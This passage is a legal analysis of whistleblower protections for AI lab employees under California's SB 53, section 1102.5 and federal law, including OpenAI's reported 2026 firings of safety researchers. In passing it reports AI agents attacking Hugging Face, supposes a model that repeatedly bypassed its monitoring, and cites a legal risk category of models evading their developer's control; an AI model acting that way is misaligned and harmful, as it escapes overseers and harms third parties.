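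It is unclear how many people this definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a court could read it to include anyone who works on information security, since the theft of model weights is a loss of property. A court could also limit it to the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Under the broad reading, the security officers who keep a lab's contact log would themselves be covered employees.

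A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The law sets a high threshold for that kind of risk. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

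- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody is known to have been hurt, and no known estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. An engineer who wanted to warn the Attorney General about the danger would need reasonable cause to believe that the same weakness could lead to a far larger attack, because the harm already done would not be enough.

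An employee may find it easier to report that the company has violated SB 53 itself. The act bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. So if a large developer skips a test it committed to in its framework, that could be a violation even if the test would have found nothing.

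Covered employees can take either kind of report to the Attorney General, "a federal authority", a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) finds it unclear whether the law means California's Attorney General or the federal one. This probably matters little, because the federal Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway. The more important uncertainty is whether a member of Congress counts as one.

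The list also omits the Office of Emergency Services. Any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to that office, but SB 53 doesn't protect a covered employee who warns it about a catastrophic danger.

### The anonymous channel and the notices

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. It must update the person who reported each month on its investigation and any action taken, so the process must let the company write to someone it can't identify. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

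The law doesn't specify who should run the reporting channel. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a company could give the job to its own lawyers, or to an executive who might be the subject of a report. It also notes that nothing explicitly bars a company from trying to find out who used the channel.

An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to claim protection from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore report it properly and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identified and dismissed them, so their main protection is anonymity.

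All frontier developers, large or not, must notify covered employees of their rights. They can either display a notice at work and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or send a written notice every year and have each covered employee acknowledge it. A lab that chooses the annual notice must first decide who is covered. Receiving the notice is good evidence that an engineer is covered, but an engineer who doesn't receive it may still be covered, because a court would apply the statute's definition rather than the company's.

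### Going to court

An employee who sues under section 1107.1 must first show that a protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in what the company did. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for "legitimate, independent reasons". This demanding standard addresses a problem that Sayidali and colleagues described, the difficulty of proving why a company fired someone.

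A court can also order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. It must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. An employee could ask a judge to suspend a notice clause before anyone is dismissed under it. This is an advantage over Rule 21F-17, which only the SEC can enforce, though few employees will want to sue their employer to keep a phone call private.

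Lawyers disagree about what a successful employee can recover. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes relief as limited to injunctions and attorney's fees, whereas the Institute for Law & AI expects damages to be available. Section 1107.1 mentions only injunctions and fees but lets employees use remedies from other state laws, so someone who reported a violation could also sue under section 1102.5. The uncertainty is greatest for covered employees who reported a danger but could not identify a violation.

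### The older law, section 1102.5

Section 1102.5, as reproduced by FindLaw, forbids employers to make, adopt or enforce any policy that prevents an employee from disclosing information to "a government or law enforcement agency". It also protects reports to a person with authority over the employee, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation, but is protected even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

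The section separately protects people who give information to, or testify before, "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry". An engineer who answers a committee's questions during an inquiry therefore has a better claim than one who sends the same committee an unprompted tip, but both must reasonably believe there is a violation.

Section 1102.5 also forbids employers from retaliating because they believe an employee "disclosed or may disclose" information. Suppose the engineer logs a call to the Attorney General's office under a contact-reporting rule, and the lab dismisses them the next morning, assuming they are about to report a crime. Section 1102.5 covers the dismissal even if the engineer has not yet disclosed anything, provided they have reasonable cause to believe the information shows a violation. Dodd-Frank would not protect the engineer until they had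 sent the SEC something in writing. SB 53's own ban refers only to retaliation "for disclosing".

An employer that violates section 1102.5 can owe a penalty of only up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee who suffered the retaliation. By comparison, large developers that break SB 53's publication and incident-reporting requirements can owe up to $1 million per violation. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that a $10,000 penalty would deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and expects private lawsuits to be the greater threat.

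### Two employees

Suppose two people at the same large lab learn that a new model has repeatedly bypassed its monitoring. One tests models for loss-of-control risks and is clearly a covered employee, while the other sells the models to businesses and clearly isn't one. The table shows which section would protect each of them, assuming their beliefs are reasonable.

| What they report, and to whom | The tester | The salesperson |
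|---|---|---|
| A catastrophic danger, with no law broken, to the Attorney General | Section 1107.1 | Neither |
| The same danger to the Office of Emergency Services | Neither | Neither |
| A false public statement about the danger, to the Attorney General | Both | Section 1102.5 |
| The same false statement to the Office of Emergency Services | Section 1102.5 | Section 1102.5 |
| The same false statement to a reporter or an outside evaluator | Neither | Neither |

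The first row is the only one in which one employee has protection and the other has none. If the lab has lied about the model, the salesperson can report the lie with nearly as much protection as the tester. This is possible because SB 53 made it a violation of state law for a lab to make misleading safety claims, or for a large lab to break its safety commitments. SB 53 also expressly preserves other employees' right to report violations under the older section.

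In practice the salesperson has a harder decision, because they have to find a violation before reporting and may not know the lab's published framework well enough to recognise one. The tester can report the danger and let lawyers work out whether the lab broke the law.

Of the five test contacts, both laws protect disclosures to the SEC lawyer and the California Attorney General's office, if the subject matter qualifies. Protection for disclosures to the Senate aide is doubtful. Neither law protects disclosures to the reporter or the outside evaluator.

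### Does a duty to report a contact "prevent" disclosure?

A prior-approval clause that covers contact with the Attorney General would almost certainly violate both laws, since a manager could block the disclosure by refusing permission. It is less clear whether a clause requiring only notice would violate them.

A lab would start with the ordinary meaning of "prevent", which is to stop something from happening. An engineer who must log a call can still make it. The legislature could have copied "impede", the broader word in the SEC's rule, which can mean merely to hinder. SB 53 also requires judges to weigh the "chilling effect" on other employees when they consider an injunction. A lab could argue that if the legislature had wanted to ban every policy with a chilling effect, it would have used that phrase in the ban as well.

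The engineer's lawyer would reply that company policies never physically stop anyone from speaking. Even a complete ban on calling the Attorney General works only because employees fear dismissal. If that fear is enough to "prevent" disclosure, a notice clause backed by the same threat could prevent it too, at least for people who will speak only if their employer doesn't find out. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and its opening findings describe whistleblower protections as "key instruments" for transparency.

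The engineer has a more specific argument based on the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which SB 53 expressly allows covered employees to use. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the state must keep the caller's identity confidential during its initial review. A notice clause would require the engineer to disclose that identity to the lab. The lab could answer that the confidentiality duty binds the state and not the caller, but its policy would still prevent employees from making the confidential call that the law offers.

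The rules on proof may protect the engineer even if the lab wins the argument about "prevents". If the engineer calls the hotline, doesn't log the call, and is dismissed for it, the lab must show that it would have dismissed them for an independent reason even if they had made no protected disclosure. But without the disclosure, there would have been no call to log. The lab might respond that it dismisses anyone who hides a conversation with a state official, whatever the subject. To prove this by clear and convincing evidence, it would probably need to show that it had dismissed other people for similar lapses.

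The lab has a further defence under section 1102.5, which doesn't apply to policies that "implement" the confidentiality of trade secrets. A lab would argue that its contact-reporting rule exists to protect those secrets. This seems to stretch the exception. Recording the name of a state lawyer doesn't keep any secret confidential, and if every security policy qualified, companies with valuable secrets could forbid almost any report. SB 53's sections contain no trade-secret exception, so the defence would work, if at all, mainly against employees those sections don't cover.

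The SEC's rule is also wider because it forbids "any action" to impede someone, which is why HomeStreet's questioning of its staff was a violation. SB 53 forbids retaliation, as well as policies and contracts that prevent disclosure. A lab that searched its contact log for a whistleblower but took no action against the person might break the SEC's rule without clearly breaking California's.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public ruling by a court or the Attorney General on whether a notice clause "prevents" disclosure under SB 53. The law has been in effect for less than a year. Luskin also observes that it permits agreements to arbitrate disputes, and arbitration is usually private, so some cases may never produce a public ruling.

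The engineer probably has the better argument about calls to the hotline, but a weaker one about contact with other agencies. Requiring notice before a contact is harder to defend than requiring it afterwards, because it gives managers time to intervene. Requiring either kind of notice would be legally riskier for a lab than the dictionary meaning of "prevents" suggests.

### Could a contact log expose someone who used the anonymous channel?

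A contact-reporting rule wouldn't normally apply to the anonymous channel, because employees use it to report to their own company. But if the lab hired an outside firm to run the channel, a rule covering all outsiders would, read literally, require employees to log their contact with that firm. The lab would have to exempt the channel to keep it anonymous.

The log could also expose people indirectly. An employee might report skipped tests through the channel in March, receive two uninformative monthly updates, and call the Attorney General in May. If the employee logged the call, the lab could link the call to the March report.

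Suppose that 40 people are covered, one of them made the March report, and only one of the 40 has since logged a contact with the Attorney General's office. With the invented figures from the earlier leak example (a 50% chance that the source would appear in the log and a 2% chance for anyone else), the probability that the logged employee made the report rises from 2.5% to about 56%. If the source could have been any of 3,000 employees, and 60 of them had logged such a contact, the probability for each of the 60 would be only about 0.8%.

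A channel that only covered employees can use is less anonymous than one open to all employees. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an April 2025 analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, described a channel for all employees. The final act requires one only for covered employees, but a lab can open it to all employees, which would make the people with the most to report harder to identify.

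### Why the law covers so few people

The April draft protected every employee of a developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model. The committee reasoned that regulators often lack the expertise to evaluate these models without inside help, and that employees may notice a danger long before anyone else does. The draft covered a narrower range of risks than the final act, applying only to those of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

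Between 2 and 5 September 2025, lawmakers narrowed the group of workers that SB 53 protects. They also removed contractors, a change the Assembly committee listed among those made "to address opposition concerns". The committee noted that outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, would lose protection as a result. Evaluators at an organisation such as METR therefore have no rights under SB 53 if a lab punishes them for a report.

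It isn't clear who asked for which change. A spokesman for Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said the September amendments followed discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Wiener said he couldn't recall the details.

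Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower coverage in an interview with the San Francisco Public Press. Gandhi said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies. Encode had also taken the labs' wish to protect their trade secrets seriously.

This is a stronger reason for limiting disclosures to the press than for limiting reports to the Attorney General. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but it must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The law requires the state to weigh the risk of exposing employees when it publishes annual statistics, but not when it passes on an individual report.

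The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed any special whistleblower rules. They argued that existing laws already protected reports about AI, and that researchers could reasonably disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial" danger. The first argument is partly right, because section 1102.5 covers every employee who reports a violation. But it doesn't cover dangers that break no law, which were the reason for adding the new sections. The second objection is a real difficulty, and the law leaves employees to judge whether a danger is serious enough before they speak.

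Critics of the final text focus on the same difficulty. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. Luskin calls the thresholds unprecedented in whistleblower law. The Institute for Law & AI points out that New York law protects employees and contractors who report a significant danger to even one person.

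A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger before it causes any harm. The San Francisco Public Press reported that most safety problems qualify only after someone has been hurt, but this overstates the restriction, because the list of critical safety incidents determines which employees are covered and does not limit what they may report. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, and does not have to prove how many people would die. Still, an engineer who has to estimate the death toll of an accident that has never happened may decide not to report the danger.

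### Complaints and lawsuits in 2026

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have filed a public lawsuit under SB 53's whistleblower sections. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised figures on covered employees' reports every year. These figures may give the first indication of whether anyone is using the law.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its latest models. The group said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, and had not done so, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Outsiders can see whether an assessment was published, but only someone inside the company can say whether an unpublished one was done and withheld. Any OpenAI employee with reasonable cause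 to believe that the company broke the law could tell the Attorney General under section 1102.5. If a company rule required employees to disclose government contacts, they would also have to tell OpenAI that they had contacted the Attorney General.

OpenAI originally opposed SB 53 but had asked California to strengthen it the month before, after the attack on Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California's November lawsuit against OpenAI could give employees more reason to contact the state, but an allegation about inadequate safeguards doesn't raise the question of what "prevents" means.

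In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued xAI and its parent company SpaceX in California, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). Kim says he complained repeatedly that the company was neglecting safety while developing its chatbot, Grok. He feared that Grok could encourage discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction (Сизов, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, 2026).

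Kim left xAI in September 2025, more than three months before SB 53's protections took effect, so his case is unlikely to test them, but it shows why they might matter. An employee who complains to managers that a chatbot could help someone build a weapon may struggle to name a law that the company has broken. Since January 2026, a covered employee with the same concern would not have to name one to be protected, if they could reasonably believe that the danger met SB 53's threshold.

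### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what it called a patchwork of state AI rules. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the order directs the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI laws and threatens to withhold broadband funding from states that don't comply. An executive order can't repeal a state law. The administration would need a court to strike down SB 53 or Congress to override it, and neither appears to have happened as of early December 2026.

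SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, but its parts are severable, so a court could strike down one and leave the others in force. Section 1102.5 is safer still because it is a general employment law that wasn't written for AI. But if a court struck down SB 53's rules on safety frameworks and misleading statements, breaking those rules would no longer violate state law. The salesperson in the earlier example could then lose section 1102.5's protection for reporting a false statement about the model.

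SB 53 also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A lab with classified contracts could therefore follow contract terms based on SEAD 3, but those terms would rarely conflict with SB 53 because the directive doesn't cover private calls to American officials. If a future federal contract also required the lab to record its employees' contacts with state regulators, the lab could argue that the contract took priority over SB 53. The exception applies only to SB 53, so the lab would still have to explain why its rule complied with section 1102.5.

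## OpenAI's October 2026 firings over contacts with outside safety groups

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni say the company objected to how they communicated with outside safety groups. Both regarded that communication as part of their jobs. Neither of California's laws protects a disclosure to an outside evaluator.

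### The investigation

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company let two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate for six days. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Balesni also worked on the company's investigation, and was separately trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models "monitorable", so that people can check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Wang co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

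On 1 September, The Information published an article about the technique behind Astra, a new OpenAI model. The technique reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak and tried to trace it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting. That month the security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

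OpenAI reportedly suspected the fired researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher then at Redwood. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI found that their chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages, which are deleted after a fixed time. Many people who worry about security use this setting routinely, so it is weak evidence of a leak. But it also means the researchers may be unable to prove what they said.

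California law generally bars employers from asking to see an employee's personal messages unless the employer reasonably believes they are relevant to a misconduct investigation. A lab can therefore look for outside contacts without a contact log, but it first has to decide which employees' phones to ask for.

### OpenAI's explanation

In its first statement, on 1 October, OpenAI said the three fired employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Nolan writes that, according to Bloomberg, some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly what the information was or who received it.

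OpenAI gave a fuller defence on 9 October, the day after the researchers published an open letter. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said its investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information".

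OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. But it told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, NPR, 2026). This suggests that OpenAI objected to at least some of what they did in that work.

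OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo that an unnamed research leader had sent to staff on 7 October. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the leader wrote, adding that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations the researchers had made to it.

### The researchers' reply

The researchers addressed their letter to the three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they were the source for The Information's article. They say they had no reason to leak the story, because it undermined their work to limit the development of models that people can't monitor.

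They also say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. The Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, and "internal policies were being developed in real time". Korbak tried to follow those policies as they stood. Balesni says he discussed his work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Wang's case instead involved an executive's email, which the company had given her access to for recruiting. She says she asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again.

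In posts on X, Korbak said that OpenAI had told him in person, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni said the company told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said she was told the reason was the email. By the researchers' accounts, OpenAI gave outside contact as the reason for only two of the three dismissals.

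| Question | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | Repeated breaches of its information policies | The stated reasons were pretexts |
| Were contacts with evaluators a reason? | It has not publicly linked the firings to METR, but says the mishandling "went beyond" that work | Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them so |
| Were the rules clear? | Yes | No, the company was still writing them |
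| Did they share confidential information? | They mishandled it, in ways OpenAI has not specified | They never gave any to people outside the company |
| Did they cause the Astra leak? | OpenAI reportedly suspected one and investigated | No |

Neither side disputes that OpenAI fired the three, that it investigated them first, or that Korbak was METR's contact. OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold details, such as protecting former employees' privacy and keeping the information itself secret. But a general accusation is hard to rebut, and Balesni has invited the company to put specific concerns in writing. The researchers' claim that the rules were unsettled should be easier to check, since OpenAI could publish the policies that applied in August and September.

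### Disclosures to outside evaluators

Whistleblower laws are generally written for employees who must go outside their normal duties to reach an investigator, but Korbak's job was to talk to the investigators, METR and Redwood. These groups could not fine OpenAI or order it to change anything, and they were not journalists. OpenAI had given them access voluntarily, so it could decide how much its staff told them.

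Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote soon after the firings that California generally protects employees only when they report to the government, to law enforcement or within their company. In a post quoted by Nolan, he said that disclosures to outside safety organisations were "not protected by any law that I'm aware of", and that they probably shouldn't be. Bullock had no firm opinion on the firings because he didn't know what the researchers shared or with whom. He added that OpenAI might have been wrong to fire them even if the law allowed it.

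Bullock's reading of the law looks right, even for evaluators who work inside the company. If a lab gave METR's researchers a desk, a login and permission to question its staff, the researchers still wouldn't be its employees or have authority over its staff, so talking to them probably wouldn't count as an internal report. Most private-sector workers in California are also employed at will, so their employer can dismiss them for any reason that isn't illegal. If the three followed the norms of the time, as they say, their dismissal may have been unfair, but that wouldn't make it unlawful.

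The fired employees might have a better legal argument if they had warned their managers about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. SB 53 protects covered employees who do this, and people who tested models or wrote safety cases could well qualify. But OpenAI could try to prove that it would have fired them anyway for their outside contacts, which the law doesn't protect. The letter describes a general campaign for monitorability and open debate, and gives no example of a specific warning.

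The three also do not claim to have exposed wrongdoing to anyone outside the company. They say they shared nothing confidential and were doing their jobs. This is a good defence against OpenAI's accusation, but it makes them hard to describe as whistleblowers, because whistleblowing normally involves disclosing what the employer would prefer to hide.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) is much more critical of the firings. On 12 September Altman called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. About two weeks later OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Two days after that, OpenAI fired the researchers. Turner, Scorah and Koch argue that when companies police themselves, each one "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". OpenAI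 disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced a breach, and it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it.

These examples support the case for giving evaluators information that a company has not chosen to share. They don't show that any of the three researchers supplied such information, and victims and outside investigators, rather than OpenAI's staff, made the incidents public.

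There is also a good argument for Bullock's view that the law should leave such disclosures unprotected. Anyone can set up a safety organisation, and its staff may later work for a competitor. A state agency that receives a report under SB 53 must consider trade secrets before passing it on, whereas a private group has only the duties it has agreed to. But this argument is weaker when the outside group is an evaluator that the company has invited in and bound to secrecy, because an engineer who tells the evaluator about a hidden incident is sharing the information with people the company chose to trust.

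### The firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner had worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. The firings followed an internal investigation, but Silicon UK noted that early reports did not make clear what the two had allegedly leaked.

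Aschenbrenner later said, as summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. He said that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed only to a line about planning for AGI (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) in 2027 or 2028. The Free Press Journal reports that he shared the document with three outside researchers.

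Aschenbrenner also said that OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written a memo criticising the company's defences against theft. He had shared the memo with board members. Mowshowitz wrote that this, if true, sounded like retaliation for whistleblowing, and that he had seen no denial. The following month, OpenAI told the *New York Times* that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure.

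Both disputes concern what employees may share with outside researchers, and both Aschenbrenner and Balesni say they removed sensitive details first. Korbak has a stronger claim than Aschenbrenner that the company had approved the contact, because OpenAI had assigned him to deal with METR, while Aschenbrenner chose to send out his document. That approval would not have covered everything Korbak might have said, and OpenAI has not disclosed what it thinks he did wrong.

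A contact log would probably not have saved Aschenbrenner's job, because OpenAI objected to a line in the document he shared, and a log would have recorded only that he had sent it to someone. A rule that let him submit the document for review before sharing it would have protected him better, because a reviewer could have removed the line or approved it in writing.

### Would a clear rule have protected the researchers?

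In their letter, the three fired researchers urged OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess. They did not ask for a contact log, but a rule that permitted such work and required employees to keep a record of it would meet their request.

In July 2026, OpenAI could have adopted a written rule for the Hugging Face investigation that let named employees talk to METR and Redwood about the attack if they logged each meeting and got approval for every document they shared. Korbak could then have pointed to a record showing that the company knew about his conversations and had approved the material. Balesni, who says he had his managers' support, would have had their approval in writing. The rule would not have helped Wang, whose dispute was about an executive's email.

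The best argument that reporting rules can protect staff is that a written rule, applied at the time, makes it harder for an employer to decide afterwards that a familiar practice was a breach. Where the rules are vague, an employee can rely only on their memory of what colleagues accepted. A written rule also lets an honest employer show that it treated everyone the same way.

However, the protection comes from the approvals. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling information, not of concealing whom they met, and a list of names and dates can't show what someone said. A complete log could even have counted against Balesni if the company thought he was talking to outside groups too much, because it would have shown how often he did so, while a colleague who logged only half of their contacts would have looked more discreet.

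A log could also have helped OpenAI look for the source of the Astra leak, but contacts that are routine for a whole team reveal very little about any one member. Suppose 50 people knew about the technique and exactly one was the source. If 40 of them had logged meetings with METR, and the source was certain to be among those 40, the probability for each of the 40 would rise only from 2% to 2.5%.

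Private chats with one researcher are rarer, so a record of them reveals more. If three of the 50 had logged contact with Greenblatt, and there was a 50% chance that the source had done so, each of the three would have about a 17% chance of being the source. These numbers are invented, and the researchers deny being the source, but the example shows why OpenAI might have wanted to question anyone who had logged contact with Greenblatt, and how it could have used such a log to identify whose phones to ask for.

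If the three researchers had left those chats out of the log, OpenAI could have fired them for the omission alone. The disappearing messages would also have looked more suspicious, because the researchers could not have said that the company already knew about the chats.

Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. An employee in that position can't search the company's systems for evidence that a manager approved a meeting. Staff would need to keep their own copies of approvals, or an evaluator such as METR would need to keep a matching record.

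A rule that recorded approvals would therefore probably have helped Korbak, and perhaps Balesni. If the rule had required only notice, OpenAI would have gained more evidence about all the researchers' outside contacts, while the researchers would have gained little to use in their defence.

### What happened next

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to the first reports by saying it looked like OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" (Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026)). On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. According to Constantin, they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and wanted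 Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

The lawmakers cited a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives had replied that the tests needed to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August. The reporting does not identify the fired researchers as the two employees, but the episode shows that Congress may learn little about internal warnings if it relies on the company.

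No reply to the October letter appears to be public as of early December 2026. The lawmakers were in the minority and could not force OpenAI to answer, but Democrats will control House committees and their subpoena power from January. None of the three researchers appears to have filed a lawsuit.

OpenAI said in October that it was still committed to using outside evaluators and that it agreed with the researchers' recommendations. One recommendation was to tell employees clearly how they may work with outside safety groups, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any such rule. The researchers say the firings have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Nobody has measured this, but the fear would be understandable. Staff who deal with METR know that OpenAI fired the employee who previously did so, but the company has not told the public what he did wrong.

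## Disclosures to Congress, the press and the public

US federal law protects employees of listed companies from retaliation if they take evidence of fraud to Congress, but usually not if they give the same evidence to a newspaper. European and British laws protect some disclosures to the press. A bill before Congress would protect AI employees who warn legislators about dangers even when no law has been broken, but it would not cover disclosures to the press.

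### Telling Congress about fraud

The law that guarantees federal employees' right to inform Congress doesn't cover employees of private companies. They rely mainly on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. Its whistleblower section, § 1514A of the U.S. Code, forbids a covered company to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten or harass an employee for giving certain information to "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress". It also protects reports to federal agencies and to supervisors. The section doesn't name congressional staff, but it covers an employee who causes information to be provided to a committee, which should include giving it to the committee's aide.

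The employee must reasonably believe that the information shows mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of another federal law against defrauding shareholders. An engineer who tells the aide only that a model is dangerous therefore has no claim under this section. The engineer would probably have a claim if they showed that the company lied to investors about the danger.

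When a company discloses risks candidly in its prospectus, its employees may have less to report. According to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". After such a warning, an employee would struggle to argue that the company had hidden the general danger, and would need evidence that it had misdescribed something specific, such as a test or an incident.

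The section applies to companies with registered securities and to subsidiaries included in their accounts. It left out most specialist AI labs until two stock market listings in 2026.

| Company | Position in early December 2026 | Does § 1514A apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft | Listed, or part of a listed company | Yes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June | Yes, since the listing |
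| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq on 19 November | Yes, since the listing |
| OpenAI | Filed confidentially for a possible listing | Not directly |

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports both listings. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI's filing became known in June, when the company said it had not decided on timing. A confidential draft doesn't register any securities, so OpenAI's staff would gain this protection only when a registration took effect.

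They might have another route, because the section also binds contractors of public companies. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court allowed employees of private firms that managed mutual funds to sue under it. OpenAI supplies technology to Microsoft, a public company. But some lower courts have since limited the ruling to wrongdoing connected with the contractor's work for the public company, so an engineer who reported that OpenAI had misled its own investors might not be protected. US courts have also generally refused to apply the section to people employed abroad, which would exclude most DeepMind staff in London.

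An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can go to federal court if the department hasn't decided within 180 days of the complaint. A successful employee gets reinstatement, back pay with interest and legal costs. No contract or company policy can waive these rights.

To win, the employee must show that the employer knew or suspected that they had made the report. A contact log could help. If the engineer logged the meeting with the aide and lost their job the following week, the company could hardly deny knowing about the meeting. But most employees would presumably rather keep their job than have good evidence for a lawsuit, and the company would have been able to retaliate because it learned of the meeting from the log.

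### Giving officials a trade secret

An engineer may need to show the aide a document that contains trade secrets. Section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret "in confidence" to a federal, state or local government official, or to a lawyer. They must do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court filings made under seal and extends to contractors and consultants.

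The SEC lawyer and the California Attorney General's office clearly qualify as recipients. A senator or a committee aide is presumably a federal official, although the section doesn't define the term. A reporter or an evaluator at METR doesn't qualify. Neither does an official of the EU's AI Office, because the section lists only American levels of government.

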